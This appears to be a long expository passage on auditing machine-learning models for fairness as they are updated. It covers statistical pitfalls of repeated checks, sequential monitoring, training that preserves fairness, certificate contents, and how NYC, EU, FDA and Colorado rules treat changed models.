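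Each re-check also gives the owner another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a statistical check wrongly passes an unfair model 5% of the time, and the owner submits a slightly different version after each failure. With fresh test data each time, the chance of at least one wrong pass in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which concerns systems that look up documents to answer questions, deals with a similar problem by counting every attempt to get a certificate toward one fixed limit on the total error. An auditor could, for example, allow a 2.5% chance of a wrong pass on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and so on, halving it each time so that the total never exceeds 5%.

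### Comparing two versions on the same people

A cheaper check is to keep the old version, run both versions on the same people and compare their gaps. Ceross and Zhu define a measure for this, which the auditor calculates separately for true-positive and false-positive rates:

D = (100 / T) × the sum over all periods of (|gap of the updated model| − |gap of the frozen model|)

T is the number of reporting periods, and D is in percentage points. A positive D means that updating widened the gap on average. The test must include only people whose data was not used in training or in deciding when to update.

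Testing both models on the same people often makes the comparison more precise, but can make it less precise. In simulations by Ceross and Zhu, correlation between the two models' predictions roughly halved the variance of the result when both models favoured the same group, but raised it by about half when they favoured different groups.

The absolute values in the formula cause a more serious problem. Suppose the frozen model approves 50% of creditworthy people in both groups, while the updated model approves 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the gap has grown by 5 points. In each period, the auditor tests 2,000 creditworthy people from the group with the unchanged rate and 500 from the other.

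The frozen model's true gap is zero, but a sample might show +2 or −2 by chance. These errors would cancel on average, but taking absolute values turns both into 2, so the frozen model's measured gap averages 1.99 points. The updated model's true gap is far enough from zero that its errors still nearly cancel, and its measured gap averages 5.04 points. The estimate of D therefore averages 5.04 − 1.99 = 3.05 points, although the true value is 5.

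Combining ten such periods cuts the spread of the estimates to about a third, but they still centre on 3.05. Testing fewer people increases the error. With 25 people from one group and 100 from the other, the average estimate is only 0.86 points. An auditor should also report each model's gap with its sign, because the signed estimates are correct on average.

The auditor sets a margin, such as 0.5 points, and calculates a 95% interval for D. If the whole interval lies below −0.5, the auditor concludes that updating reduced the gap. If it lies above +0.5, the auditor concludes that updating increased the gap, and if it lies between the two, that any change was within the margin. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

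The interval is usually calculated with the bootstrap, which resamples the audit data many times and recalculates D for each sample. A percentile interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. A basic interval is the mirror image of the percentile interval around the original estimate. For example, if the estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −3 to 0, the basic interval runs from −4 to −1. The percentile interval is inconclusive because it includes 0, but the basic interval is entirely below 0, which indicates that updating reduced the gap.

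Ceross and Zhu compared percentile and basic intervals in 2,000 audits of simulated models whose true change they could calculate. Switching from percentile to basic intervals raised the number of correct verdicts from 78 to 376 and wrong ones from 3 to 43. Thirteen of the wrong verdicts were for a reduction that had not happened. The share of verdicts that were wrong rose from 3.7% to 10.3%. An owner who tried both methods and reported the more decisive result would mislead people more often, so the auditor should fix the method and the margin before seeing any results.

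Most of the audits were inconclusive with either method, even with 1,250 people in each of ten periods. A more cautious method with guaranteed coverage was inconclusive in all 6,000 audits across three test cases. The models were logistic regressions, so the exact counts may not apply to deep networks, but the bias from absolute values can affect any model.

D also depends on how the auditor weights the records. In an example with US census data, regular updating narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points when every record counted equally. When each record counted for the number of people it represents, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points. In both calculations, the false-positive rate for Black people was higher under the updated model than under the frozen one. Ceross and Zhu therefore want audit reports to give each group's rates under both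 models, along with the target population, the data, the interval method and the margin.

### Approving updates in advance

An owner that updates its model every week cannot wait for an audit each time and would prefer to know beforehand which changes are acceptable.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider how an owner could change a model after an audit without changing any answer the auditor has seen. Suppose the model refuses every loan applicant in both groups, so the parity gap is zero. Group B has 200 possible applicants, and the auditor has asked about 100 of them, chosen at random. The owner could then switch to a model that still refuses those 100 and everyone in group A but approves the other 100 in group B. The gap would now be 50 percentage points, but repeating the auditor's questions would not detect the change.

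The auditor can choose the questions more carefully. This requires knowing what type of model the owner uses. The auditor then keeps asking until all models of that type that fit the answers have nearly the same parity gap. Suppose the auditor knows that the model approves everyone above some income. If it refuses someone with an income of 29,900 and approves someone with 30,000, the cut-off must lie between the two. If the owner then switches to another model of this type and those two answers stay the same, the parity gap will hardly change.

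This leaves the owner almost no room to update the model, because the cut-off cannot move by more than 100. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) makes the same objection in general terms: the number of questions grows with the number needed to reconstruct the model, so fixing the answers practically fixes the model. The protection also fails if the owner switches to another type of model, since a deep network could give the agreed answers at 29,900 and 30,000 and treat everyone else differently. The available program is even more limited, because it searches among linear models and handles only two groups (*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, 2026).

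Ajarra and Basu ask the owner to tell the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor doesn't need to know how the current model works, only a sample of its decisions. From the planned models, the auditor picks out the "prospect class", those that keep the audited parity gap:

prospect class = all planned models f for which |gap(f) − gap(f*)| ≤ ε

Here f* is the planned model whose gap is closest to that of the current model, and ε is a tolerance.

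For example, the postcode network has a gap of 20 points. Suppose the lender is considering three replacements with gaps of 19, 21 and 5 points. The first two tie for closest match, and with a tolerance of 2 points the prospect class contains both. It excludes the model with the 5-point gap, which is the fairest of the three by this measure. The method tests whether an update preserves the gap, not whether the gap is acceptable, so a regulator would also have to set an upper limit and allow updates that reduce the gap.

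A set of planned models is weakly auditable if, for any chosen accuracy and confidence, a limited sample is enough to find one model that keeps the gap. It is strongly auditable if a limited sample is enough to find every such model and no others. Weak auditability suits an owner that wants one approved replacement, but an owner that wants to keep choosing among models without asking again needs strong auditability.

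The required sample depends on how many different ways the planned models can treat the groups. A standard measure of a model type's flexibility is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of people whom models of that type can sort into approvals and refusals in every possible way. For models that draw a straight line through two input fields, the VC dimension is 3, and three people can be sorted in 2³ = 8 ways. If two of them are women and one is a man, those eight results give only five different gaps between the women's and men's approval rates: −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100 percentage points. Ajarra and Basu base their "SP dimension" (for statistical parity) on the number of different gaps, so in this example it is log₂ 5, or about 2.3.

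They prove that a set of models is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite, and that the sample needed grows at least in proportion to that dimension. Any finite list of models is both weakly and strongly auditable, but the samples can be large. If we take the constants in their bound for weak auditing at face value, a list of 1,000 models requires about 86,000 decisions for an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence.

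Sets with an infinite VC dimension are not auditable in either sense. This rules out approving "any neural network" without a limit on its size. A network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, so approval is possible in principle, but the sample needed could be enormous for a network with millions of weights.

For sets too large to list, Ajarra and Basu draw models at random and estimate what share keep the gap. This shows roughly how much freedom the owner has, but it does not confirm that any particular model outside the sample keeps the gap. They tested this with a logistic regression as the current model and small neural networks or random forests as possible replacements. With 1,000 decisions, the estimated share was within half a percentage point of the true one. They also report that errors in the parity gap stayed below 0.5 points, but their summary of results gives 2.3 points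 for the COMPAS data.

An approval of this kind covers one measure for one population. An auditor could instead approve a range of populations for one fixed network. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, calculate a limit for this from the weights:

average loss in the new population ≤ average loss in the old one + ρ × L

The loss measures prediction error. ρ is the average distance people's input fields would have to move to turn one population into the other, and L limits how much the loss can change per unit of distance. If L is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1, the loss rises by at most 0.05, provided that people with the same fields remain equally likely to repay. This limit does not apply directly to approval rates, because even a tiny change in income can flip a yes-or-no decision at the cut-off.

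### Training that keeps the network fair

Verifiers can rarely prove that a trained network is fair, but proving it is much easier for a network that has learned almost nothing. If all the weights are zero, everyone gets the same output, so the protected field can't affect it. *Correct-By-Construction* uses this as the starting point for a training method that aims to preserve individual fairness at every step.

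Networks train poorly when their weights start at exactly zero, so the method starts with small random weights and uses Fairify, the solver-based tool described earlier, to prove that the starting network is fair. This worked for all six data sets and took between 2 and 38 minutes.

Training then has to avoid teaching the network to use the protected field. The paper gives two conditions, either of which is meant to keep a fair network fair. For each weight, the adjustments that the different protected values would cause must either add up to zero or all be the same. To meet the first condition, the method uses randomised response, a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. For each training case, it keeps the person's true protected value with probability

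p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise replaces it with another value at random. Here k is the number of possible values, and the developer chooses γ so that the expected adjustments cancel out. With two groups and γ = 0, the method keeps the true value half the time, so the recorded group is no better than a coin toss.

The online learning rule from the previous section shows how the cancelling works. Suppose the protected field is +1 for group A and −1 for group B, its weight is zero, and an applicant with a score of 0.4 repays. The weight changes by 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.06 if the field is +1 and by −0.06 if it is −1. If a coin flip sets the field, the average change is zero.

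But the actual change for a single applicant is never zero. Even when the change is averaged over 64 such applicants, the batch size in the experiments, the weight typically ends up about 0.0075 above or below zero, which is enough to change the decision for someone very close to the cut-off. *Correct-By-Construction* therefore claims in its main theorem that an updated network is "expected to be individually fair", which is a statement about averages. Larger batches make deviations from zero smaller and rarer but do not rule them out.

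The paper's conclusion that nobody needs to verify the trained network afterwards seems too strong, given the theorem. The researchers checked the trained networks only by flipping the protected field for people in the test data. No decision changed in any of nine combinations of data set and attribute, whereas with ordinary training only about 80% of people on average kept the same decision. This is good evidence that the method works, but it does not prove that it works for every possible applicant, so the auditor should still run a verifier on the final network.

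Average accuracy fell slightly, from 80.8% with ordinary training to 80.2%, and training on the census data took only 2% longer. Accuracy fell most on COMPAS, from 72.5% to 67.8%. In the other combinations, it fell by at most half a point.

A lender could use the same method for every later update, starting each time from a network that a verifier has certified. The auditor would also need evidence that the lender followed the procedure, such as the signed training records from secure hardware described earlier. Like the evaluation of the repair tool ProF, this one does not test the simpler option of deleting the protected field, and neither approach prevents the network from learning a proxy.

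### Monitoring decisions as they arrive

Monitoring requires no access to the network and can catch changes that the owner never announced. But if an auditor tests each month's decisions at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm for a perfectly fair model is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% within a year and 71% within two years.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, found the same problem in experiments with real data. When they repeated an ordinary test as they added data, the false-alarm rate rose above 50% in some cases. One correction is to halve the permitted error rate with each test, but by the twelfth test it has fallen from 5% to about 0.001%, so only a very large difference would trigger an alarm.

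Their alternative treats the audit as a gambling game. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the model favours one group. In each round, the auditor looks at one decision from each group, and the gambler's money changes by this rule:

new amount = old amount × (1 + λ × (a − b))

Here a is 1 if the model approved the person from group A and 0 if it refused, and b is the same for group B. The gambler chooses the bet λ before seeing the decisions. If both groups have the same approval rate, a − b averages zero, so no betting strategy can make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the gambler's money after every pair of decisions and raise an alarm at 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

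The postcode network approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. With λ = 0.4, the gambler's money grows by 40% when the model approves only the person from group A, which happens in 36% of rounds. It shrinks by 40% when the model approves only the person from group B, which happens in 16%. In the remaining rounds it stays the same. Overall, the money grows by about 4% per round and reaches 20 units after roughly 76 rounds. Detection takes longer when the auditor doesn't know the gap and has to adjust λ based on earlier rounds, as happens in practice. A gap half as large takes at least four times as long to detect.

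An auditor who only cares about gaps larger than a tolerance ε can run two games at once, one for each direction, and subtract ε from the difference in each. The alarm then sounds when either gambler reaches 40 units.

The test can continue after the owner retrains the model. Chugg and colleagues prove that the limit on false alarms still holds if the model and population change, as long as the gap stays at zero throughout. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the test detected the change. They guarantee detection only if the gap eventually opens and stays open, so the test may miss a gap that lasts a few weeks. By contrast, *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* assumes the model stays fixed throughout the audit, so an update halfway through would invalidate its result.

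The absence of an alarm does not prove that the model is fair, because the auditor may not have enough data yet. A confidence interval for the gap is more informative, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that an ordinary one is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees. A pointwise sound monitor has, say, a 95% chance of being right at any one moment, while a uniformly sound monitor has a 95% chance of never being wrong. An auditor who will act as soon as the interval crosses a limit needs the uniform guarantee.

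The stronger guarantee requires wider intervals. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple formula for the margin of error after n tests:

margin = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

For a rate estimated from 1,000 tests with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points under the corresponding formula for a sample size fixed in advance.

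That paper covers tests inside a network, so its formula is also useful for an internal re-check. Suppose an auditor edits the direction that carries race in the updated network and counts how many decisions change. If none change, the auditor needs about 4,200 tests to conclude that the rate of changed decisions is below 5%, but can choose to stop testing at any point. The formula for statistical certificates in the section on proofs needs only 59 tests, but the auditor must commit to that number beforehand. If tests take a lot of time or computation, fixing the number is clearly better.

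The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* also assume that the process behind the decisions stays the same. If a model shows no gap for 9,000 decisions and an update then creates a gap of 20 points, the average gap over all 10,000 decisions is only about 2 points after another 1,000 decisions. The auditor should therefore restart the monitor at each known update, or use only recent decisions.

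In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) built a tool that can do the latter. The auditor writes a rule such as "raise an alarm if the approval rates differ by more than ε", and the tool applies it to all past decisions or to a moving window. It can also smooth the rates when there is little data. The researchers used it on a public European Union database to examine content moderation in the Google Play Store in December 2025. Automated systems made over 90% of decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month, but often less than 80% of those about German content. The researchers needed no help from Google because the law requires large platforms to report these decisions.

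A simple threshold of this kind does not account for chance variation. If a fair model approves half of each group and the window holds 100 people from each, the measured gap will exceed 10 points in about one window in seven. The auditor can reduce false alarms with a longer window, but will then notice real changes later.

Even a model whose decisions pass these tests can gradually make one group worse off. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that tracks the difference in average credit scores between two groups. A repaid loan raises a person's score by 1 and a default lowers it by 1, so each event changes the average of a group of N people by 1/N. The monitor subtracts these known changes from the scores it has recorded, estimates the original average, and adds the changes back to get the current one. It makes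 no assumptions about how the bank decides, so the bank can retrain its model without invalidating the result.

However, the auditor must know how each event changes people's scores, and the guarantee is only pointwise. In a simulation, a policy that gave creditworthy people in both groups equal chances of a loan led to a larger difference in credit scores over time than a policy that maximised the bank's profit. An auditor who checked only the error-rate gap in each round would have preferred the first policy.

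## Setting the scope and expiry of a certificate

After finishing these checks, the auditor records the result in a certificate so that an employer, a court or a later auditor can rely on it without repeating the work. The certificate must show exactly what the auditor established and when the result stops applying.

### What the certificate has to contain

The first entry identifies the model by hashes of the weights, the cut-off, and the code that fills the input fields. For a rented model, the auditor can record only the provider's name for it, the settings, and the date of each request.

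The next entry defines the property in full and gives any tolerance. "The model is fair" is too vague, because the postcode network satisfies individual fairness but has a parity gap of 20 points. The certificate should also name the decision it covers, because discrimination can move to another stage. In Facchini's ride-sharing example, after platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, researchers no longer found discrimination when drivers received requests, but they found it when drivers cancelled accepted rides.

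For a proof, the population is the range of values that the verifier covered in each field, while for a rate it is a set of real applicants from a stated place and period. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that its threshold for flagging biased decisions worked poorly on a population other than the one used to set it, so it recommends setting the threshold again for each deployment.

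The entry on method lists the tests, sample sizes and time limits. Undecided cases need their own entry, which covers inputs the verifier could not settle and people with no recorded group. The last entries list the updates the owner may make without a new audit and the events that end the certificate. Someone at the company has to report those events. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes criteria for New York's bias audits that treat governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for measuring disparities. Naming a person responsible for updates fits under governance.

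A certificate for an invented employer's shortlisting network might read as follows:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.2, with hashes of the weights, cut-off and form-reading code. The network has no input field for sex. |
| Decision | Who gets an interview. Later stages are outside the certificate. |
| Population | Applicants for office jobs in New York, January to June 2026 |
| Use of sex | In layer 3, the auditor moved 1,000 randomly chosen applications to the midpoint between the averages for men and women. No decision changed, so the rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. |
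| Unequal results | 300 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women got interviews, a gap of 2 points (95% interval: −2 to 6) |
| Undecided | Other layers and directions; 150 further applicants who did not state their sex, of whom 45 got interviews |
| Permitted updates | Up to six refits of the last layer, using the same input fields. Each must pass the layer-3 test on 1,000 new applications before release. |
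| Ends | On 31 August 2027, or earlier if the employer makes any other change to the model, cut-off or code, recruits for a new kind of job, or gets an alarm from monitoring |

Including the 150 applicants of unknown sex could lower the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's from 28 / 30 = 93% to 77%. This would happen if the 45 of them who got interviews were all men and the other 105 were all women, which would make the rates 345 / 1,045 = 33.0% for men and 280 / 1,105 = 25.3% for women.

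The limit is six refits because each one is another chance to pass by luck. A version that really changed 0.3% of decisions would pass the test about 5% of the time. If all six refits changed that many, at least one would pass about 26% of the time.

### How the rules treat a changed model

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit every year but does not require a new one when the tool changes. An employer that retrains its hiring tool the day after the audit can therefore rely on the old result for almost a year. The figures may be out of date even on the day of the audit, because they normally come from past use of the tool. Cen and Alur add that the employer may leave particular periods out of the data if it discloses this.

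The audit reports each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a long-standing rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The postcode network's ratio would be 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish that figure and keep using the network.

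If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the audit compares the shares of each group that score above the median. This can miss a disparity at the cutoff an employer actually uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to check it against the Act's requirements before it goes on the market, and again when the system changes. This check is called a conformity assessment. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, though it may rent a language model from someone else. Providers of hiring and credit systems do the assessment without an outside assessor.

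Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. Article 15(4) requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as happened in the three rounds of lending described earlier. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

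These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and credit. For systems inside regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives owners a reason to release early and to describe later updates as minor.

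The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers agree changes beforehand in a predetermined change control plan. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan contains the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application (Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024)). The "permitted updates" entry in the example certificate works the same way. The FDA's system is stricter than the EU's for hiring tools, because the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, whereas the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own.

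Colorado has moved away from regular assessments. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies that use high-risk systems to assess their impact every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. On 14 May 2026, before those duties took effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). The new law drops the annual assessments and the general duty of care but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). A company must also explain an adverse decision and offer a human review on request.

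SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later. xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, which led to a stay on enforcement that also covers the new law. According to LawFuel, the stay lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI will file only once the state has finished its detailed rules. Enforcement was still suspended when the attorney general scheduled a hearing on those rules for 26 October 2026 (Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

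None of these rules requires routine inspection of a network's weights or activations. Local Law 144 audits measure outcomes, the FDA's plans rely largely on performance tests, and Colorado requires explanations. The EU Act goes furthest, because providers must document how they designed and trained the system, and Article 74 lets authorities demand its source code if tests and documents prove insufficient. But source code does not reveal what a network has learned, as the first section explained. A company, contract or court would therefore have to require the internal checks described in the earlier sections.

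### Audits under the New York law

Few employers have published the audits that New York requires. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and often found nothing after clicking through almost 20 pages.

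These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no report may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is complying. Their sample was also skewed towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates.

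The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Withholding the audit is rational for the employer, because the city's fines cannot exceed $547,500 a year, by Wright and colleagues' calculation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could be used as evidence in a much larger discrimination claim.

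Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and the researchers show that the missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8, as in the example certificate. Employers and auditors also tended to post each new audit at the previous one's web address, which erased the old results. A regulator that wants to know whether an update made a tool less fair therefore needs a public register that keeps every audit.

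The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in December 2025 (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's own review had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

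Drawing on interviews with auditors, Groves (2024) reports in *Code & conduct* that the law gave them a standard test and led some companies to adopt better practices generally. The auditors' greatest obstacle was getting the data. Most employers rent their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's model or training data. Getting access would be even harder for an audit of internals.

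### Whether to regulate outputs or the algorithm

Most American bills against discrimination by AI focus on outputs. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, surveyed 75 state and federal bills. About 82% of those aimed at discrimination required tests or audits of results, while only two of the 75 restricted the data a system may use. An early Illinois bill would have barred AI systems from considering an applicant's race, but the version that passed regulates effects. It has applied to employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

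The chapter argues that a network's results can be observed, but it has no intention for a court to discover. Removing race from the inputs may protect a discriminatory system, because its owner can say that race played no part while the network relies on proxies for race.

The legal basis for this approach in the United States is less secure. Under Title VII, the main employment statute, an employee can challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but still loses if it refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have served as well. Critics doubt that this will stop proxies, because a network uses a proxy precisely when it helps to predict the employer's target. An audit could help the employee by showing that the developer can remove an attribute with little loss of accuracy,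 since the edited network may then be the less discriminatory alternative.

The constitutional doubts go back to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had qualified at roughly twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates. The Supreme Court treated this as intentional discrimination against those who had qualified. It held that an employer may take such a step only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The legal scholar Martha Minow warns that an employer who tests an algorithm on applicants and then changes it because of the results could face similar claims. The Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions strengthened these doubts.

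Federal policy has moved in the same direction. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). The order left Title VII in place, so employees can still sue. In July 2026, the administration proposed action against state AI laws and specifically mentioned Colorado's former ban on "algorithmic discrimination" (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

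These doubts strengthen the case for inspecting the algorithm. If courts narrow liability for unequal results, claimants will need evidence that a system treats people differently because of race or sex, and an intervention on the network can supply it. Inspection before release also lets a developer correct the design before applicants receive results, which Kroll and colleagues considered legally safer than changing the results afterwards. Title VII forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, so a hiring tool could not lawfully use them to close a gap in results. An edit could instead apply one formula to everyone, but developers need data on race or sex to find that formula, and courts have yet to settle whether this is allowed.

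Neither inspecting a network's internals nor testing its outputs is enough alone, because each can miss discrimination. A proof about the group field would miss it in the postcode network, and an output test would miss it at the bank that sought out reluctant borrowers in Black districts. The chapter therefore goes too far when it suggests that examining outputs may be the only effective way to scrutinise AI. But internal searches of large language models remain incomplete, so for these models output tests should be the minimum and inspection an addition.

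### When to audit again, and who pays

Audits at fixed intervals are the easiest to enforce. Everyone knows when they are due, their cost doesn't rise with the number of updates, and nobody can argue over whether a change was big enough to require one. But if a company updates its model every month, a yearly audit examines one version in twelve, and any discrimination in the other eleven harms applicants.

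Auditing a model after every change keeps the evidence matched to the current version. But an owner who updates the model weekly would need 52 audits a year, and might delay a correction that would make it fairer. Exempting planned changes reduces the number of audits, but someone then has to decide which changes fall within the plan. Audits triggered only by changes to the model will also miss changes in the applicants, such as people moving between the postcode network's two districts.

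Continuous audits can catch both kinds of change, including unannounced ones. Groves favours routine or even continuous audits because risks can arise at any stage, from collecting data to the way staff use the system. However, some applicants suffer before an audit detects the problem. The company must also keep records of every decision and, for most measures, of each applicant's group. Chris Chambers Goodman, in *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* (2025), argues that applicants must therefore give up some privacy by disclosing personal information and letting the employer keep it. In Europe, the July 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

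The employer usually pays for these audits, even when another company controls the model. Groves recounts that early drafts of New York's law placed the duty to audit on vendors, but after heavy lobbying it fell on employers alone. Facchini objects that proposals for continuous auditing assume that whoever monitors a system can also change it. When the model is rented, these proposals assign the monitoring to a company that neither makes the changes nor sees when they happen. Facchini would instead tie re-audits to changes in the model, which would require providers to give more reliable notice of those changes than they do now.

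Splitting the work between the provider and the employers would cost less. If 100 employers rented the same hiring model and each had to repeat the internal checks after an update, they would pay for 100 audits of identical weights. Instead, the provider could commission those checks once per version and pass on the certificate. Each employer would need to measure only the results among its own applicants. New York already allows employers to pool their data for an audit of a shared tool, which partly explains why the 18 reports that Wright and colleagues found included only 13 distinct ones. Pooling saves money, but a pooled average can hide a large gap at one employer.

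Vendors may accept more of the cost if courts hold them liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, which supplies hiring software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent.

Until then, an employer can require the provider by contract to announce changes to the model, and end the certificate whenever one is announced. The employer can also send the model the same few hundred invented applications every week and compare the approval probabilities with those from the audit. If they shift by more than the usual variation between runs, something has changed, and the employer could suspend the certificate while an auditor checks whether the bias has changed too.
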